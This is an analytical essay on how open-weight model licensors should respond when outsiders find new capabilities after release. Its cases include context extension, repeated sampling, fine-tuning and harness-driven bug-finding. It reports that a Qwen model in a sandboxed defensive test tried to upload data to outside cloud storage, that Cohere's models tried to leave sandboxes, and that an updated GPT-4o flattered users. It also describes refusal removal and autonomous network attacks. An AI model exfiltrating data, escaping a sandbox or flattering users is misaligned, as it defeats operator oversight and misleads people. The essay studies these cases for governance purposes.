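# What licensors of open-weight AI models should do when new capabilities are discovered after release

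## Why a released model can turn out to do more than its publisher reported

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, a large language model that anyone can download and run. Six days later the software-security company Semgrep reported that GLM-5.2, given little more than a prompt and some code, scored higher than the coding agent Claude Code at finding a common type of access-control flaw. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes the result as a surprise. Z.ai had published coding scores, but eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) points out that these are not direct proof of skill at security work.

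A finding like Semgrep's is a post-release discovery, meaning an ability that someone demonstrates after publication and that the release documentation did not report. Many such discoveries are harmless. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison gave a model on a laptop only the raw numbers inside a small neural network, and it correctly named the computer game that the network had learned to play. Flaw-finding is a more difficult case because attackers can use it as well as defenders. How the publisher should respond depends first on what it hands over when it releases a model and on who handles the model afterwards.

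### From licensor to user

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it generates its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls a model "open-weight" when anyone can freely download its weights. The larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI published in August 2025 has about 117 billion weights, stored as a file of about 65 gigabytes, and runs on a single data-centre chip. Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones because the training data and most of the training process usually stay private.

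The licensor is the company or group that publishes the weights and sets the terms of their use. GLM-5.2 uses the MIT licence and gpt-oss uses Apache 2.0. Both are permissive licences, which allow nearly any use and are not withdrawn by the licensor. Some licensors add an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses they forbid. OpenAI attached a usage policy to gpt-oss.

The weights come with a model card, a document that describes the model's abilities, tests and limits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that it is called a model card rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around these weights and decide for themselves how to keep those systems safe.

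Most users download model weights from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face and never deal with the licensor. The file they get is often a derivative model, made by a downstream modifier who compressed the original, merged it with another model or trained it further. For example, the copy of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on Willison's laptop was a compressed 17-gigabyte version from a community account (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*).

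People without the hardware use an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access. In *GLM 5.2*, okuvshynov tested Z.ai's model through the provider Fireworks because the model ran far too slowly at home. A further layer of services, such as OpenRouter, passes each request to one of many models. The licensor may sell access too. Moonshot AI did so when it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, but demand exceeded its computing capacity within three days and it stopped taking new subscriptions. Krywko (2026) notes in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot still planned to publish the weights that month, after which other organisations could host and modify K3.

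The answer a user reads in an app may come from a modified copy of the model, running on a provider's machine and reached through a router, and the app's maker may never have been in touch with the licensor. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such chains often cross jurisdictions and make it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm.

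### A test score is a lower bound

Whoever tests a model chooses the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the time allowed and whether to train the model for the task beforehand. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for any effort to get a model to show the most it can do. A test score measures the model and the elicitation together. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) criticizes published results in general for mixing what the model can do with what the surrounding software lets it do. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about "a testing configuration".

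A little notation makes the consequence plain. Write S(m, e) for the score of model m under elicitation set-up e, and let E be all the set-ups that somebody could afford to try. What the model can do is then the best score available anywhere in E:

C(m) = max S(m, e), over all e in E

A licensor tests a model with only a few of the methods that could draw out its capabilities, so its best result is a lower bound on what the model can do. The set of available methods also grows as people invent techniques, computing gets cheaper, and better tools appear. The best performance anyone can get from the model can therefore keep rising for years, even though its published weights stay the same.

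Evaluators acknowledge that their own results can understate what a model can do. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with larger budgets and repeated submissions, but still describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it used one simple set-up and left out more elaborate search methods.

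This argument applies only to the score on a given test, which can overstate what a model can do in practice if the questions leaked into its training data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses this problem, drawing on the International AI Safety Report. A single run can also score high by luck, and Semgrep warns that its own result rests on one task, one dataset and one run. The most awkward limit for a licensor is that a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the model could score. A model that scores 40 could have a true maximum of 42 or 90.

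### Three ways to raise the score

**Prompting and repeated attempts** don't change the weights and need the least skill. In gpt-oss, a keyword in the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) sets how long the model reasons before it answers. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, the larger model scored 50.4% at the low setting, 92.5% at the high setting, and 97.9% at the high setting with tools. OpenAI published all of these figures. If it had tested only the low setting, the first user to change the keyword would have found that the model could do much more than OpenAI had reported.

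Licensors commonly report a model's success rate on a single attempt, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but a user who tries many times can do much better. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, fifty attempts give about a 92% chance. This only helps a user who can recognise a success, for instance by checking whether a program runs. Without such a check, the usual substitute is to take the model's most common answer, which fails if that answer is wrong. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that such voting brought no improvement for gpt-oss on two biology tests.

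**Scaffolding**, also called a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. Semgrep's harness lists the points at which a web application accepts requests and directs the model to each in turn, so the model doesn't have to work out where to look. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolding for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 0.488 across four benchmarks without help. With the best scaffold, it beat the much larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four. Part of that gain came from tests with a shortcut that software can exploit every time, so it will not carry over to every kind of work. The result still suggests that an older model could become more capable after release, because each new generation of models may build better scaffolds for the last.

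The size of the effect varies widely. SemiAnalysis lists nearly equal scores for GLM-5.2 on one coding benchmark, 81.0 with one harness and 82.7 with the best. Tools can even lower a model's score. At its low reasoning setting, the smaller gpt-oss model had a lower competitive programming rating with a terminal (1251) than without one (1366).

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a published model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. It changes the model's weights and can improve its performance substantially. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's gains in coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's own comparison, the score on a harder coding benchmark rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Few outsiders have Z.ai's data, computing power or staff, but all of them could download GLM-5.2.

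Smaller changes can also improve a model's performance. Willison reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a very small Qwen model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Critics dispute the framing, and one says that Astra took the same steps a human researcher would. The edit also fixed the model's tendency to loop while reasoning, which Qwen's model card had warned about. It is partly a matter of taste whether to call the result a new ability or a repaired one, but the user gets a higher-scoring model either way.

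Casper and colleagues call the gap between a model's advertised abilities and what simple modifications can bring out a "capability overhang", and say that nobody understands these gaps well for open-weight models. The gap need not be large. Wallace and colleagues ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on gpt-oss, in which the licensor trains the model towards a dangerous ability before release to see how capable it becomes. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They expected no dramatic shift in general ability, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training of the same kind, and they found that extra scaffolding helped very little in cybersecurity. If a licensor has already trained a model extensively, outsiders probably have less to find, at least with the techniques available at the time.

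### Ability, refusal and tendency

Reports of what a published model "can now do" often run together three findings that call for different responses.

A model's abilities include anything it can do when somebody tries to make it, and these may include tasks it has been trained to refuse. In the gpt-oss study, the released model scored 0.0 on one set of long-form biology questions only because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to greater ability and partly to the removal of refusals, which they could reduce to nearly zero without harming the model's general performance.

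Refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that even specially hardened training can be undone in minutes with a few dozen examples. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, likewise reports that people who host GLM-5.2 themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts. Licensors should therefore expect someone to strip the refusals from their models. This reveals a new ability only if the stripped model does something that the licensor believed it could not do. A licensor that reports a score of zero without saying that refusals caused it leaves others to discover what the model can do without them.

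A tendency is something a model does unprompted, or more often than anyone intended. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a Qwen3.8 model that, inside a closed test environment, tried to send a diagnostic file to remote storage in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere sells competing models, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test. The finding would matter if it held up, but sending a file is not a new capability. One verified success is enough to establish a capability, but a single episode can't establish a tendency because it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs or under what conditions.

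A model can also develop new tendencies when others modify it after release. Bengio and colleagues cite models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code, which then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The licensor of the original weights never published a model that behaved that way.

### What the licensor can take back

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show what publication changes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of its pre-release evaluations tracked this tendency, and that it went ahead although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit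 the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Both steps worked for everyone at once because every copy ran on machines OpenAI controlled.

OpenAI cannot make users of gpt-oss-120b adopt a new system prompt or stop the old file from working. The model had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI acknowledged at release that it would be unable to add safeguards later or revoke access. Because of this, when Wallace and colleagues assessed the model before release, they gave more weight to marginal risk than in earlier releases. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what other available models and tools already allow.

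After publication the licensor still controls:

- **Its own download page and model card.** It can correct the card, add a warning or stop offering the file. The UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, though it cannot undo the release.
- **New versions, and the terms on which they appear.** Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing and gave early access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Copies of GLM-5.2 already downloaded were unaffected.
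- **Its hosted service,** if it runs one. There it can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, as the provider of a closed model can.
- **What it says in public,** including whether it confirms or disputes an outsider's finding.

The publisher has no control over the copies on other people's machines, the derivative models made from them, or the settings and filters that other providers choose. It also cannot see what people ask those copies to do. According to eWeek, an organisation that runs GLM-5.2 itself is responsible for access controls, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and enforcing any usage policy.

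## Abilities that outsiders found in models already published

By the summer of 2023, hobbyists had quadrupled the amount of text that Meta's LLaMA could handle at once, using weights that Meta had intended only for approved researchers. Since then, outsiders have got better results from published models by sampling them hundreds of times, retraining them for tens of dollars and building better software around them. The early discoveries were mostly welcome, but many of those made in 2026 concern hacking, and the licensors have said little about them.

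### Longer inputs for LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and a leaked copy was online within about a week. Its context window, the most text it could take into account, was 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), or about three printed pages, and its output became incoherent beyond that length.

In June, four months after the release, a developer known as kaiokendev published a way past the limit. LLaMA marks each token's place in the text by rotating pairs of numbers in its internal representation. For the token at position m, pair i turns through the angle m·θᵢ, where

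θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d), with i running from 0 to d/2 − 1

and d is the length of the vector that the model rotates. The early pairs turn fast and separate neighbouring tokens. The late ones turn slowly and show roughly where in the text a token stands. Meta had trained the model only on positions within the 2,048-token window, so later positions produced combinations of angles outside anything in training. Kaiokendev divided every position by four. A token at position 8,000 then received the angles of position 2,000, inside the trained range, and a short fine-tuning adjusted the model to the tighter spacing. The change took a couple of lines of code.

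Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta had reached the same idea independently. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023), they stretched LLaMA to 32,768 tokens with no more than 1,000 steps of further training, and they acknowledged kaiokendev's post as concurrent work. Within days, a Reddit user called bloc97 found a way to stretch the window without further training and with only a slight loss of quality. To stretch it by a factor s, bloc97 replaced the base 10000 with 10000·s^(d/(d−2)). The fastest pair then turns as before, so neighbouring tokens stay distinct, while the slowest turns s times more slowly.

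The same community produced a refinement called YaRN that August, and licensors now mention it when describing their own models. *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026), a notice from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经), lists a native context window of 262,144 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash, extendable to 1 million with YaRN.

The hobbyists' evidence was mostly perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. A model with good perplexity at 8,000 tokens hasn't broken down at that length, but it may still be unable to find and use a specific fact in the text.

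### Two hundred and fifty attempts at a bug

DeepSeek published DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in June 2024 and reported that it solved 12.7% of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software in which a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. Six weeks later, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model solved 15.9% of the 300 problems in a smaller version of the benchmark with one attempt per problem. With 250 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct fix for 56% of them. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from systems built on stronger closed models.

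Brown and colleagues call the share of problems with at least one correct attempt "coverage". If problem j has a success chance of pⱼ per attempt, the expected coverage of n problems after k attempts is

c(k) = 1 − (1/n) Σ (1 − pⱼ)^k

If the model had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 20 attempts would have solved about 97% of them. It actually solved 56% after 250 attempts, so the problems must differ greatly in difficulty. The model solves some almost every time, many once in dozens or hundreds of tries, and some perhaps never. Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, often follows a smooth curve, roughly c(k) ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b)) for positive constants a and b. A licensor could in principle run a few dozen attempts, fit the curve and estimate the coverage that a user with a larger budget would get from several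 hundred.

The method was also cheap. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set with five attempts per problem, for about $11 in total. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

The 56% figure depends on having the benchmark's own tests to identify a correct fix, and a programmer facing a new bug may have no such tests. On mathematics questions without an automatic check, Meta's Llama 3 models produced at least one correct answer to more than 95% of questions when sampled 10,000 times on each, but the usual methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred samples. Security work often avoids this problem, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack worked.

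### A thousand examples

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in September 2024 as a general chat model with better mathematics and coding than its predecessor. Four months later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions, each paired with a long worked solution from one of Google's Gemini models. They also controlled how long the new model reasoned: when it was about to stop, their software suppressed the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked and corrected its work.

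The score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, or from 8 problems solved to 17. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 49.0% to 59.6%. The fine-tuned model already solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems without the "Wait" trick, which attracted a lot of attention. Training took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips, about seven chip-hours, or a few tens of dollars at rental prices. That excludes the cost of the Gemini solutions and of the experiments that led to the recipe.

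Muennighoff and colleagues lean towards the view that the 26 minutes of training uncovered an ability the model already had rather than creating one, and their comparisons mostly support this. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and reached 53.3%, only slightly better than the 50% from the chosen thousand. If the model had been learning mathematics from the examples, the larger set should have helped more. However, a thousand examples picked at random from the same pool gave only 36.7%, so the result also depended on knowing which examples to choose. The solutions in the examples came from a stronger model, and some of the gain may come from imitating its habits.

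The distinction matters less to a licensor than it sounds, because the base model, the recipe and the examples are all public. Alibaba also had reason to expect the result, because in November 2024 it had released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size that scored 50% on the same competition.

### Better harnesses for finding security flaws

The same pattern is more alarming in vulnerability research, the search for exploitable mistakes in software, than in mathematics. Vulnerability research became a policy matter in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a closed model with unusual skill at it. Officials and companies began to discuss export controls and how far behind other models were.

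By late May, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo had compared several open-weight models with Anthropic's closed Opus in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*. The open models trailed Opus on the harder targets when run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but a better harness closed most of the gap. Because Anthropic builds Claude Code around its own models, it is hard to say how much of the original gap came from the models themselves.

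Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched Opus on every test. It has the same base model as the earlier GLM-5, and Iozzo concludes that post-training (the later training that teaches a base model to follow instructions and use tools) matters more than architecture.

In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of IronCurtain, the open-source framework that Iozzo used, argues that the feats credited to frontier models depend on the software that directs them. Using IronCurtain, the developer reproduced some of those finds and then discovered new flaws in widely used software, with GLM-5.1 as well as with two Anthropic models. A previously unknown flaw is better evidence than a benchmark score because the answer can't have been in the training data. But "any model" is too strong. Iozzo got different results from GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 with the same framework, so the model also matters.

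Other teams reported similar results:

- SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes a security review by a small Qwen3.6 model running entirely on a Mac laptop. On a financial app and a voting app it produced about as many findings as much larger cloud models, including some that they had missed, though "only with the right scaffolding". The number of findings says little about how many were correct.
- Two open models can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM-5.1 approach break-in exercises differently, and that together they matched Claude Opus 4.7 across ten scenarios. The pair had twice the token budget of either model alone, so part of the gain is just more attempts.
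- Semgrep's test of GLM-5.2 needed no special software. The model scored 39% against 32% for Claude Code, on a measure (F1) that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, at a cost of roughly $0.17 per flaw found. Semgrep's own pipeline, which has a purpose-built harness, scored 53–61%.

Responsibility is hard to assign for the DeepSeek and GLM pairing because neither company published a model with the combined ability, and neither could discover it by testing only its own model.

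Most of this evidence comes from sources with a commercial interest in showing that harnesses matter. Semgrep sells a harness, SRLabs works in security, and the IronCurtain developer has a framework to promote. Their agreement is still some evidence that harnesses matter, because they used different models and tasks.

### Government testers and Kimi K3

Government evaluators have less commercial interest in their findings, and they now work quickly. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its release, and judged the model's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits (working attacks on a known flaw) when it runs as an agent, so a user who wanted that help would not have to remove any refusals first.

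The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured nearly the same lag on 70 narrower tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. Both gaps were smaller than those AISI measured in 2025.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had made K3 available through its own service on 16 July and had announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so outsiders made this discovery before the weights were public, and Moonshot had four days to act on it.

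The evaluators gave K3 two kinds of task. One was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits and gets credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at such work. K3 never gained full control over what the target executes, which is the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

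The other task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

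With one success in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, someone who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one complete attack. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route, all of which would make K3 look more capable. But each attempt stopped at 100 million tokens, which may have understated K3's ability by cutting it off before it ran out of useful moves. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the evaluators to a selection of their tests, and the overall estimate for K3 rests on ExploitBench alone. The evaluators call the assessment preliminary, and it is mainly useful for comparing K3 with GLM-5.2 on identical tasks.

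Not every outside assessment measures something a user could act on. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes one by the US research organisation MITRE, in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered over 90% of a set of multiple-choice questions about offensive security. The paper concedes that such tests have limits. They show that a model has learned the material, whereas K3 had to carry out the attack.

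### A rare habit in a Qwen model

In October 2026, Cohere reported Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's attempted upload. The model, a preview of Alibaba's next architecture, had been on Hugging Face since 24 August and had passed three million downloads (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

Cohere was testing Qwen3.8 on a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. The model's task was defensive, to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools were installed, read the network settings and then tried to upload a test string to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing. The sandbox had no outside connection, so no data left it. In a second run of the same task, the model wrote a correct rule.

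Cohere says the behaviour occurs in fewer than one call in 100,000. At exactly that rate, a licensor would need about 300,000 test calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a service that handles 10 million agent steps a week, it could occur up to 100 times a week. Licensors will find few behaviours this rare before release, and a user is likely to be the first to encounter one.

To look for a trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own network command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model targeted an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. After Cohere added an option to the command that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

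These percentages sound far worse than one in 100,000, and much of the dispute is about why. For the model to contact a suspicious address unprompted, it must start a network command and then fill in that address:

P(contact) = P(command) × P(address | command)

In its follow-up, Cohere supplied the command, so it measured only the last term. Critics whom Cornelißen cites say the supplied text may have steered the model towards a network address. Cohere replies, correctly, that the original attempt happened without such help, but that attempt was a single episode.

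Critics also object that Cohere published one trace, which ends before the result of the upload attempt. The 64 addresses that the model generated in the follow-up include Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders. VentureBeat found nothing at the Beijing storage folder's address, though the folder may have existed at the time of the test. The most serious gap is that nobody has run gpt-oss, Llama or DeepSeek through the same set-up. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the behavior is specific to Qwen or something that many agents do very rarely.

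Most outside researchers suspect the behavior is left over from training. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments, and if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, a model could learn to do this and occasionally repeat it elsewhere. Cohere lists this as a possibility but says it can't distinguish it from deliberate design, for which there is no evidence. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch the company had seen its own models get very creative in trying to leave their sandboxes.

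Cohere competes with Alibaba and also sells its models to governments, which it urged in the same post to impose conditions on where models come from. These commercial interests aren't a reason to ignore the result. Whoever is right about the cause, an agent with network access should be able to reach only the addresses its operator has approved.

### What the licensors did next

No licensor in these cases is known to have withdrawn weights or amended a model card because of what an outsider found. The cases do include three other kinds of reaction.

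The most common response from licensors is to build the discovery into a later product. Meta's researchers published on context extension within days of the hobbyists doing so, and in August 2023 Meta released Code Llama, which accepts inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, have a reasoning mode that users can switch on and a setting for how long it runs, which is close to what Muennighoff and colleagues had added from outside. DeepSeek is not known to have commented on the repeated-sampling result, but when it launched its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it reported majority-vote scores over 64 answers alongside single-attempt scores. This doesn't prove that the outside work caused the changes, since Alibaba and DeepSeek were working on reasoning models anyway.

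Licensors usually stay silent when a finding is unflattering. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that Z.ai did not respond to questions about the tests of GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it did not answer TechCrunch's questions either. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) records that Alibaba could not be reached outside business hours on the day of Cohere's report, but the company had not answered VentureBeat or The Register by the following day either. Moonshot kept to its release timetable after the joint assessment of K3. Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* (2026) reports that the weights went up on Hugging Face on 27 July, four days after the assessment, as a download of about 1.56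 terabytes.

The remaining reaction is to be more careful with the next model, as Z.ai was when it delayed the GLM-5.3 weights. Axios reported that Z.ai announced the delay on 14 August 2026 and planned to wait two weeks. The announcement came eight weeks after Semgrep's test of GLM-5.2 and five weeks after CAISI's. Z.ai gave its own model's abilities as the reason and did not mention the outsiders. Even so, the delay is the clearest instance of a licensor changing how it releases a model because of a hacking ability.

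Licensors had no need to respond to some of these findings. Meta didn't need to issue a warning about longer inputs, and a company has done nothing wrong if its model turns out to be better at mathematics than advertised. A correction would have been most useful for the security findings, but the licensors said least about those.

### Selected successes and missing thresholds

These cases are a poor guide to how often outsiders find new capabilities, because people publish when a trick works. For every *s1* there are presumably many fine-tuning runs that improved nothing, and nobody has counted them. The reported gains are subject to the same selection, so a doubled competition score may not be typical. The cases do show that large gains are possible at very low cost and can arrive within days or weeks.

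Several of these findings also show a model catching up with existing models. *s1* brought Qwen2.5 to about the level of Alibaba's own reasoning model. In the harness results, open models came close to closed ones that were already on sale. The marginal risk may still be larger than a benchmark comparison suggests, because a downloadable copy is more useful to an attacker who fears being monitored or banned.

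None of these discoveries is known to have pushed a model past a danger threshold set by its licensor, but this is weak reassurance because in most cases the licensor had published no threshold. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had none in place when they released the three earlier models. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although under its former name, Zhipu AI, it was among the companies that promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to define intolerable risks and publish how they would stay below them. The Kimi K3 assessment compares the model with its rivals, not with any limit set by Moonshot. OpenAI set a limit for gpt-oss and ran a worst-case fine-tuning test against it, but none of these discoveries concerns gpt-oss.

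*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that developers differ widely in their safety practices and have no commonly adopted standards for open releases. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises DeepSeek and Alibaba for releasing capable models without presenting evaluations that others could compare, so the public has to take their word that the releases are safe.

Licensors sometimes release a model without basic documentation. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, a larger relative of the model that Cohere tested, it had not yet published a technical report or a model card, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Anything an outsider finds in such a model is undocumented, and the licensor has no earlier claim to correct.

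## Four views on who should act

CAISI reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits. Z.ai, the hosting platforms, the inference providers and the developers building on the model could each have responded. Whether Z.ai should have been the one to act depends on what a licensor owes others once the weights are public.

People who write about open-weight models give four main answers to the question of who should act. Most accept more than one, and they differ mainly over which should matter most.

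### Decide before release, and leave a margin

On the first view, the decision that matters is whether to publish the weights. The licensor fully controls that decision but loses control after publication, as Casper and colleagues describe. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights it has already published.

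Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed the framework with Z.ai itself. It adapts an older framework for advanced models. Many of the older framework's safeguards assume that the developer can screen customers, filter requests or roll back a release. A licensor loses those controls when it publishes a model's weights, so Tse and colleagues want licensors to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

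To set that level, the licensor considers where people might run the model, who might misuse it, what they could get it to do and how much harm society could absorb. The licensor judges the model's abilities by what a well-resourced team could extract through fine-tuning. Such a team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for people with no technical skill, so the licensor can't rely on most users' lack of skill to prevent misuse.

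In simplified form, the licensor publishes only if

S + g < L

where S is the best score from its own worst-case tests, g is an allowance for what outsiders will add later, and L is the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. Tse and colleagues put no number on g. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues that gives some idea of its size. Most of the techniques in that study, such as better prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have done. Many beat a twentyfold increase. The right allowance still varies by model, and was probably smaller for gpt-oss because of its extensive earlier training.

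Under this view, the licensor has little to do about the published model when a new capability is discovered. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and say only that if a model moves into the red zone after release, mitigation must shift to "ecosystem-level responses". The licensor's main task is to apply the lesson to its next release. They give the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example, where Z.ai finished its safety evaluations before publishing the full weights. Z.ai is praising its own conduct here, but the sequence matches what the view recommends.

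The hardest objection is that nobody knows how large the allowance g should be. A small allowance fails when someone invents a better technique, but if it had to cover every future technique, almost no capable model could be published. Williams and colleagues doubt that upstream developers can predict every risky modification.

Defenders of the view reply that a licensor should leave a wider margin when its estimate is uncertain, and that it can adjust its caution to the model. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and accept simpler checks for those well behind. They also recommend staged release and access for vetted researchers as options between publishing and withholding. A licensor can also shrink g by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, since outsiders can't easily bring out what a model never learned.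 Casper and colleagues report that this has worked for some biological knowledge, but they leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

This is a reasonable answer for the next model, but it doesn't help people already running GLM-5.2. Casper and colleagues don't claim that a licensor's work ends at release. They want better methods for tracing modified models, and they list withdrawing and replacing hazardous models among strategies that are outside their paper's scope but may still be crucial.

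### The licensor keeps duties after release

Other writers start with the people who rely on the licensor's statements. A company that chose a model based on its model card may be relying on a statement that a later discovery has made false. Outsiders can publish their own corrections, but only the licensor can change the original card or issue new terms.

The legal side of this view goes back to the first responsible-AI licences, which allow people to use and modify a model but forbid certain harmful uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor and colleagues, 2022) made the case for them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to three documents. The licence makes the acceptable use policy legally binding, and the model card provides the safety information on which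 both are based.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that the three documents rarely work together. Almost every model had a card, but they counted an acceptable use policy for only 21.2%. That count excludes Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it.

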